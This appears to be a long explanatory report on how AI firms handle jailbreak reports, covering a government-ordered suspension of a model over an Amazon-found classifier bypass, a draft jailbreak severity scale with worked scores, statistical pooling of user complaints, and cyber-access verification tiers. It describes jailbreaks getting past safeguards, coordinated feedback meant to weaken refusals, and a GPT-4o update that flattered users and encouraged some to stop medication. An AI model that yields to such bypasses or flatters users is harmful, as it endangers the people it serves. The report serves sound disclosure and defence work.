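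The missing date matters for judging how Amazon and the government behaved. If Amazon told Anthropic on 10 June, Anthropic had two days to respond. If Amazon called the White House first, Anthropic may have had no chance to respond. By comparison, CERT/CC normally gives software vendors 45 days before it publishes a flaw.

Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made matters worse. Kahn reports that the news site Axios quoted an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The source suggested that consulting her might have raised tensions and led to the controls. One anonymous source is weak evidence about motives, but a company that needs an outside opinion to convince a government would do better to agree on the reviewer with that government first.

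### How each side judged the bypass

The administration's reasoning is known mainly from press reports. CyberScoop writes that Amazon and another researcher reported jailbreaks within days of the release. Officials reportedly concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

There was a reasonable case for caution. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserved for trusted partners. It would have been hard to establish in three days how much more the technique could extract. The government could also lift a suspension, but not undo an attack on a hospital. An official who saw the bypass as a serious exposure would have seen a company that called it minor as unwilling to fix it.

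Anthropic complied but called the decision a misunderstanding. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a summary of its statement that day, says the company considered the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

Anthropic later published a comparison in which three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had a lot to gain from this result, but anyone with Amazon's paper could check it because the same models were available to outsiders.

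Moussouris defended the model more strongly than Anthropic did. She founded the security firm Luta Security, helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers hadn't bypassed a safeguard, because finding a fault, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day. She also thinks Anthropic couldn't meaningfully prevent the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

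Anthropic describes the output as a demonstration of an exploit, and Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches, but they may be talking about the same code. Programmers often check a repair by writing a test that tries to trigger the original fault. Run on an unrepaired copy, this test can show how to exploit the fault.

About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter said that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the letter is useful evidence about what other models could do, but not about what Amazon had found.

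Amazon's tests used software with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which the researchers had planted faults. Such tests can show that a request gets past the classifiers. But weaker models found the same faults, so the tests couldn't show whether the technique would also reveal vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, which the government had most reason to fear. A trial on faults that the weaker models had missed would have been more informative.

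### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it seems at odds with the department's order.

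The 99% figure covers one technique, and a new wording might get past the classifier more often. The repair also made the product worse for honest users, as Moussouris had predicted, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, but even a small one can affect many people. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, of which 100 use Amazon's technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.2% of the others. It would block 99 of the 100, but also about 2,000 more harmless requests.

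When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so a user who asks about them may still get an answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The repair therefore helps mainly if the technique works on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, which Amazon didn't test.

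Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, without saying whether the government had required them before it would lift the controls:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside them.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
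- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation. The promise to notify officials matters most to outsiders, because a researcher who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak should now expect the company to tell the US government. A company that makes such a promise should say so on its reporting form. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

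### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into broad groups. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

Anthropic also began drafting a more detailed scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July it published an early version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Staff score a jailbreak on four axes.

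Capability gain measures how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit collections and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs an expert to pick out what works. If the capability gain is zero, staff stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0 (informational).

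Breadth depends on how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a narrow technique may help with only one of them.

Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique scores high if the prompt works the first time and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. Skill here means skill with language models, because capability gain already covers hacking expertise.

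Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It gets the full score if the technique is already public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A company's treatment of reporters can therefore affect how severe a jailbreak is rated, because a researcher who is ignored may publish it and so raise its score.

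Staff add up the four scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The highest totals count as critical, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the level afterwards but never lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed flaw.

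For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

### How it differs from the scale for software

The equivalent for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that FIRST, an American non-profit association of security response teams, owns CVSS. The system scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and 9 or more is critical. The rater answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet, whether they need an account, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much the attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The current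 version, 4.0, sorts the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups that experts have ranked, and derives the score from the group.

Log4Shell shows how the two scales differ. This vulnerability, made public in December 2021, was in a logging component used by a huge number of programs. Its CVSS base score is still 10, as it was then, because an unpatched copy is as easy to attack as ever. Anthropic applies CJS to a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the vulnerability, but it would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

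A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that staff used for comparison. The rating can fall without any work by the company, because other developers release better models.

A scale for jailbreaks could easily have the same drawbacks as CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers the draft alongside two other systems that security teams use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) has staff answer a few questions to reach a decision, such as repairing the flaw at once or waiting for the next regular update. Both exist because staff can't tell from a severity score alone how likely an attack is or what to do. CJS combines possible damage and likelihood in one total, so a dangerous jailbreak that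 few people know and a minor one that many people use can get the same total, even though they need different responses. Staff should therefore keep the four separate scores too.

Other scales rate different things. Intigriti still considers CVSS suitable for many AI security findings, and it would work well for the hotel customer's leak. The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* adapts CVSS to AI, partly because CVSS doesn't adequately cover inputs crafted to manipulate a model. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the scale used by 0DIN, an outside bounty programme, which runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how much prohibited content a model produces. A bypass that got a model to recite a banned recipe from a public textbook might score high on this scale, although it gave the user nothing new.

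### Scoring two invented reports

Two reports to the invented company show how CJS works. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and has equal weight, and totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to CJS-1 to CJS-4. The equal weights and cut-offs are invented.

A student reports that a phrase popular on social media makes the assistant list a server's weak settings, which the classifier should have blocked. A free scanner produces the same list, so the capability gain is 0 and the report is informational, however well the phrase works.

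A security researcher privately reports a method that gets the assistant to write expert-level attack code for many kinds of software. Each attack takes days of skilled prompting. The method scores high on capability gain and breadth but low on the other axes.

| | Student's phrase | Researcher's method, confidential | Researcher's method, after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
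| Breadth | Not scored | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 | CJS-4 |

In the last column, someone has posted the researcher's method online, which makes the jailbreak critical even though the model hasn't changed. When the company first receives the report, it should decide what it would switch off if the method were posted.

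Now suppose the free scanner misses one minor setting, and staff give the student's phrase a capability gain of 1. They then have to score the other axes. If they give it 2 for breadth and 4 each for ease and discoverability, the total is 11. The phrase moves from CJS-0 to CJS-3, with a higher total than the confidential method for writing attack code.

Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the seriousness by the same amount. If each point triples the seriousness, a two-point difference makes one bypass nine times as serious as another. Few security teams would believe that the student's phrase is nine times as serious as the researcher's method. The size of this problem depends on how many points each axis carries. The company could reduce the problem by capping the calculated level at one above the capability gain. The student's phrase would then be CJS-2 at most, and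 the researcher's method would stay at CJS-3.

### What an agreed scale could have changed in June

By Anthropic's comparison, Amazon's finding had a capability gain of 0 and would have been rated CJS-0. An official could have objected that Fable 5 might find the same vulnerabilities faster or more reliably than other models, and scored the gain as 1. Under the invented cut-offs, that one point could have raised the finding two or three levels. Anthropic also published the scale after the dispute, and it supports Anthropic's position, although Amazon helped draft it.

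With the scale, both sides could still have tested how much more an attacker could get from Fable 5 by using the technique than from other public models. If they had agreed beforehand which models to compare, who would run the tests and what level justified a suspension, they could probably have had a first answer within days. This might have shortened or prevented the suspension.

No score could have settled how much risk the government should accept while it waited for the results, or whether export controls were the right response. The controls depended on users' nationality, and CyberScoop notes that they didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which had similar abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who favours tighter control of AI, questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision. He wanted Congress to write rules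 for testing and approving advanced models. A shared scale has little influence on decisions if officials distrust the people who calculate the score, or can raise the score whenever they think it understates the risk.

The choice of models for comparison can also hide a problem that several companies share. In July the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, one poorly protected model lowers the score of similar jailbreaks in all the others, and every company can use its rivals' weaknesses to excuse its own. Because attackers could switch to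 another model, this may be a good reason not to withdraw a single product, but it leaves no company responsible for fixing the shared weakness. The invented company should therefore calculate a second score that leaves out jailbroken rivals, and use it to plan long-term repairs.

The scale the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Ferreira, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, so they could at least start from the same questions in another such disagreement. But they can't make a government use the scale, and it is useful only for jailbreaks that someone reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they find.

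A company that adopts a scale should keep its ratings of unrepaired jailbreaks as private as its list of unfixed flaws, because a critical rating may mean that no repair is in sight. It can tell the reporter the rating at once and publish it after the repair. Moussouris's account revealed the wording that Amazon's researchers had used, but it appeared while Fable 5 was offline, and the new classifier was in place when the model returned. If the model had still been running, her account could have helped others repeat the bypass.

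## Learning from edge cases and ordinary users' reports

Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by looking for one. Most people who run into a fault in an AI system do so by accident and will never fill in a security form. They press a thumbs-down button, complain on social media or close the window. A company can learn very little from one such signal, but many of them together can reveal faults in situations that no tester thought to try.

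### What ratings record and what they miss

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a general release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. It has also used ratings as a reward signal in training, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly.

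An average rating can hide a serious fault. Suppose users normally press thumbs-down on 2% of answers, and a new version goes badly wrong in 1% of conversations. Even if users press thumbs-down on 10% of the answers in those conversations, the overall rate rises only to 2.08%.

Users also have to recognize a bad answer before they can report it. A parent who reads a wrong dose in a friendly, confident answer may well press thumbs-up. Automated checks catch some of what users miss. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its small model o4-mini after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content.

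The best-known failure of ratings came two months earlier. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes user complaints that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

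The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings also misled OpenAI before the release, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings, and it released the update.

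By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when ratings are good.

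Dai and colleagues suspect that social media helped force the quick withdrawal. The fault affected all kinds of users, who could post funny or shocking screenshots of it, and likes and reposts showed how many others agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered those stories, but no single update explained them, and OpenAI couldn't fix the problem by restoring an old version. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. A company that relies on public outcry will learn late about harms that develop slowly or affect a small group of people with few followers.

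### Pooling small reports

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic method called aggregated individual reporting. People who use or are affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it. Whoever runs the scheme decides beforehand which patterns would lead to action, then pools the reports as they arrive and looks for those patterns.

Two American systems show why pooling reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from such analysis. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, is designed to find side effects that appear more often than expected after a particular vaccine. A single report of a side effect proves little, but an unusual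 number of them leads to an investigation.

A developer that runs its own reporting scheme has the logs and can repair the system, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. A customer can run one too, and Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. An outside body such as a charity is more independent, but it sees little beyond the reports and often runs out of money.

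### A test that runs as reports arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, present a statistical test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have reported. If the first share is more than β times the second, the test should eventually raise an alarm. The company chooses β, the groups and the acceptable risk of a false alarm.

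Suppose that 10% of the people who ask the invented company's assistant about medicine doses do so by voice, and that the company sets β at 2. It wants to know whether voice users send more than 20% of the reports about wrong doses. One version of the test works like a gambler who bets that they do. The gambler starts with a score of 1, and each report multiplies the score by

1 + λ(x − βμ),

where x is 1 if the report comes from a voice user and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the voice users' share of the population (0.1), and λ is the size of the bet. With λ fixed at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, each report from a voice user multiplies the score by 1.4 and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. The published version adjusts λ after each report.

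If voice users send exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9, which equals 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The chance that the score ever reaches 200 is then at most one in 200. A company that tests ten groups this way has at most a one in 20 chance of any false alarm, and it can check the scores after every report without increasing that chance.

If voice users send 30 of the first 75 reports, the score is 1.4^30 × 0.9^45, or about 211, which sets off the company's alarm. If they send only 15, the score is about 0.3.

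The alarm shows that voice users are overrepresented among the reports, but they may just be readier to complain than other users. Let b be the highest possible ratio of a group's reports per harmful answer to the average. An alarm then means that the group's rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. If b is 1.25, voice users get wrong doses at least 1.6 times as often as the average user. If b is 2 because the app asks for feedback after every voice conversation, the lower limit is 1, and the feedback request alone could explain the alarm.

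The company can check that explanation by rerunning the test on the same reports with β set to 3, which is statistically valid. If voice users keep sending 40% of the reports, the new score will reach 200 after about 235 reports. Even if b is 2, voice users' rate of harm must then be at least 1.5 times the average.

Underreporting is harder to detect. Suppose voice users make up 10% of the population and get twice as many wrong doses as average, but send half as many reports for each one because they have to open another screen to complain. They will then send 10% of the reports, the same as their share of the population, so the test will probably never raise an alarm. The company shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that a group is safe, particularly if the group finds the report button hard to use.

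The test also requires the company to define the groups in advance and know how large each one is. The simplest version assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of reporters stays the same over time, although researchers can relax this.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups by age and sex, with β set to 2 and a 10% risk of a false alarm. The betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Published studies later confirmed the pattern. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, while a company reviewing reports about its AI system usually won't know which problem to look for.

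The researchers also simulated complaints about refused mortgages, using real data on 115 groups of applicants. When people with weak finances complained most, even though they were not the ones wrongly refused, the test raised an alarm sooner but tended to flag groups that had suffered less. With the best-informed complainants, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports the betting version needed from 638 to more than 16,000. A company should therefore start with a low β and treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate.

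### When people organise their reports

The test would also be easy to manipulate. By the same arithmetic, 16 reports in a row from voice users would raise the score from 1 to about 218, so 16 people who agreed to complain on the same evening could set off the alarm. Dai and colleagues cite review bombing, in which crowds coordinate hostile reviews of a product, as a reason to take this danger seriously.

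Attackers may use feedback to weaken safeguards as well as to embarrass the company. If ratings go into training, anyone who can create enough accounts can press thumbs-down on refusals until the model refuses less. Attackers can also complain that a classifier blocks too much in order to get it loosened. The company should therefore never let ratings or report counts loosen a safeguard automatically. It should also keep its alarm thresholds private, as it does its classifier settings.

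Accepting reports only from inside a real conversation and counting each account once helps limit coordinated false reports. But people with a genuine complaint organise too. If a charity for blind people asks its members to report wrong doses in voice mode, the company will see the same sudden burst of reports as it would from a false campaign, even though the charity may be right.

Staff can settle the matter by checking conversations that nobody reported. Suppose they check 1,000 random voice conversations about doses and 1,000 typed ones, with names removed, and find 40 wrong answers in the first set and 20 in the second. If the two error rates were really the same, there would be only about a 1% chance of a difference at least that large. A campaign could influence this sample only by flooding the assistant with medicine questions. Anthropic's Clio system could help find such conversations.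 Dai and colleagues describe how it groups a batch of Claude conversations by similarity and then has Claude label the groups, which can reveal uses the company hadn't thought to look for. Clio doesn't show which conversations went badly for the user.

### From the father's report to a new rule

The father's one report about paracetamol is enough to show that two published rules conflict, without a statistical test. Staff still have to find out what kind of fault they have. They can give his question and the rules to several colleagues, who each work out the right answer separately.

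| Fault | What the colleagues find | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | They agree on an answer, and the assistant gives a different one | Retrain the model or change its instructions |
| Gap in the rules | They can't find a rule that covers the case | Write one |
| Conflict of rules | They cite different rules and reach different answers | Decide which rule comes first |

Here, some colleagues would give the dose on the packet and others would refuse because the child is under two. Retraining the model before anyone has decided which rule should apply would only make it follow one of them more consistently, possibly the wrong one.

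At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final version. Reports from the public are one regular source of changes, alongside internal testing, new safety policies and new products. The invented company could use a smaller process in which the person responsible for the medical rules drafts a change, a children's pharmacist checks it, and the heads of safety and product approve it. One of them should make the final decision, because a disagreement could otherwise leave the old conflict in place for months.

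They might let the assistant repeat the dose printed on the packet if the packet gives one for the child's age. If it doesn't and the child is under two, the assistant would have to give no dose and refer the parent to a doctor or pharmacist. It would never be allowed to calculate a dose itself. This would help the father without telling someone who wants to cause harm anything that isn't on the packet.

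Before release, staff write test questions close to the new boundary. The questions cover children of 20, 23 and 25 months, packets with and without a dose for the child's age, and parents who ask again after a refusal. As with a reported fault, each question needs many runs, and about 300 without a wrong answer give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Staff should also check that the assistant hasn't become more willing to give doses of other medicines. A trial that measures only user ratings would be a poor guide, since worried parents will probably prefer a version that always names a dose.

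The father's question should stay in the test set permanently. When OpenAI described its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, it said it planned to add cases from real use to the questions it uses to check its models against the Spec. Retraining can take a while, so the company could put the new rule in the system prompt in the meantime, much as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

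The company then publishes the new rule with its date and a short explanation of the old conflict. It should wait until the fix works everywhere before mentioning that people could get a different answer by asking twice.

### Asking the public about the rules

Pharmacists can say which dose is safe, but their expertise doesn't settle whether an assistant should write erotica or one-sided political speeches. OpenAI has tried asking a wider group about such questions. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people across 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. The participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choices.

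OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Disagreements were concentrated in politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

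A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher could infer preferences that the automated system missed, for example that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and were less willing to change rules that users can't override.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. Overruling participants on political targeting was reasonable, since a person ranking four answers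 to one request isn't asked to consider what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. But it also means the survey was only advisory. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

Averaging people's views can also hide disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants wrote or rated for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to discuss Islam or the power of men over women. In a follow-up study with 982 people, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking of two answers about 75% of the time, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. A shortened set of up to four compatible criteria per request did about as well,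 but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A company that bases its rules on such a summary may satisfy the average participant while repeatedly overruling the same minority.

Anthropic took part in a comparable experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. Researchers trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and Anthropic later added one principle drawn from the work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. Dai and colleagues argue that nearly all research of this kind gives the public a say only during a system's development, and that people also need a way to object once it is in use.

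### Showing reporters what changed

In 2020 and 2021 volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result, so the volunteers couldn't tell whether their reports had made any difference.

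OpenAI has done somewhat better. In its release notes of 12 September 2025, it credited public input with clarifying two named sections of the Model Spec. But it also mentioned "several other improvements" without listing them, and a participant could not learn from the notes what became of a particular suggestion.

The invented company can be more specific with little extra work. It gives each written report a reference number and, when reports lead to a rule change, lists their numbers beside the rule. For people who only pressed a button, it can put a note in the original conversation, such as "You marked this answer as wrong. We have since corrected it." It should say that a report caused a change only if staff recorded the connection when they made the decision. Otherwise, staff could be tempted to credit users with changes that were already planned.

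The company should update the father when staff confirm the conflict, when they decide which rule comes first, and when the repaired assistant is available. The last message should include the new rule and invite him to ask his question again. If the company had decided that the assistant should keep refusing, he would need an explanation even more, because without one he would probably mistake the next refusal for the same fault and report it again.

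## Deciding requests for exceptions to the limits

The hospital tester's letter could mean any of three things. She may think the classifier blocked something the company's own rules allow. She may accept the limit but want the company to lift it for her, because the hospital has authorised her work. Or she may think everyone should be able to do what she was trying to do. Staff need to ask her which she means, because evidence that settles one request may be useless for another.

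| Request | What staff have to decide | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistaken block | Whether the rules allow this request from anyone | The blocked conversation |
| Loosen the limit for her | Who she is, whether the hospital authorised the work, and whether she can keep her account safe | Identity checks and the hospital's confirmation |
| Change the limit for everyone | Whether the company would give a burglar the same answer | Tests of the likely harm and benefit |

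The hospital's letter helps only with the second request. The third request goes to the people who write the rules, as the father's report did. They can learn little about how the general public would behave from the good conduct of approved testers, because the company chose those testers for being trustworthy.

### Correcting a mistaken block

Staff should look at the whole conversation, since the tester may not have typed the words that triggered the block. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how a classifier interrupted his work with Claude although he had no plans to attack anything. Anthropic's classifiers screen everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, so a line in a scan report the tester attached could have triggered the block. Staff don't need to see her passport to decide this, because if the rules allow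 a request, they allow it from anyone.

Attackers can learn from replies to appeals, as they can from replies to reports, so the company should limit how many appeals each account can have open. It should answer each appeal by naming the published category the request falls into.

A refusal can prevent some appeals by offering the user another way to do their task. OpenAI published an example in which a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a known vulnerability in React, a tool for building websites. One possible response warns the user and suggests rephrasing the request or joining the company's access programme. Rephrasing wastes an honest user's time, and an attacker would try it anyway. In the other response, the model refuses to write the exploit but offers a scanner that finds vulnerable versions, or rules for spotting attacks in logs. The hospital tester only wanted to check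 for a known weakness, so the scanner might be all she needed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has the most fully documented procedure for requesting looser limits, the Cyber Verification Program, which it launched in April 2026 alongside Claude Opus 4.7. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because so much of it is dual use.

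The original programme let approved applicants do high-risk dual-use work but still blocked prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. Anthropic writes that context, meaning who is doing the work and on what authority, separates legitimate dual-use work from harmful dual-use work.

In October Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three tiers. The table gives the conditions on Anthropic's help page in early December.

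| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
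| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All applicants describe their work. Individuals also need a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. They also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and that they replace the keys connecting their software to Claude at least every seven days.

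Red Team Access requires much more. A company whose own staff attack its systems to find weaknesses must prove it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

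The tester's scan would probably fall under Defense Access. But an owner or administrator has to apply for the whole hospital, and the approval doesn't carry over to her private account. If she wants to break in to prove the weakness is real, the hospital needs Red Team Access. Her letter might not help much, because Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry. It warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

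Most participants also have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. The French trade site LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. The hospital has reason to weigh this exchange carefully, because its stored conversations may describe weaknesses it hasn't repaired. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

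Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users also run into mistaken blocks. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), tells them to check first that they are using the approved account and that the activity isn't prohibited. They can then send the details through a false-positive form, and staff review that block.

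*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of Defense Access, one of Anthropic's access tiers. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. With the ordinary safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The 46 blocks aren't necessarily mistakes, because Anthropic reserves simulated attacks for the higher tiers. The four successes show that Defense Access sometimes allows a full attack, though all four could have come from a single easy challenge.

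### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it added tiers with stronger verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic gave more organisations access, while Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber capabilities of its new Astra model.

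OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red covers advanced, authorised security tests. Individuals can apply only for Blue. After approval, a user or administrator must still switch on the looser limits, which reduces the chance that someone uses them by accident.

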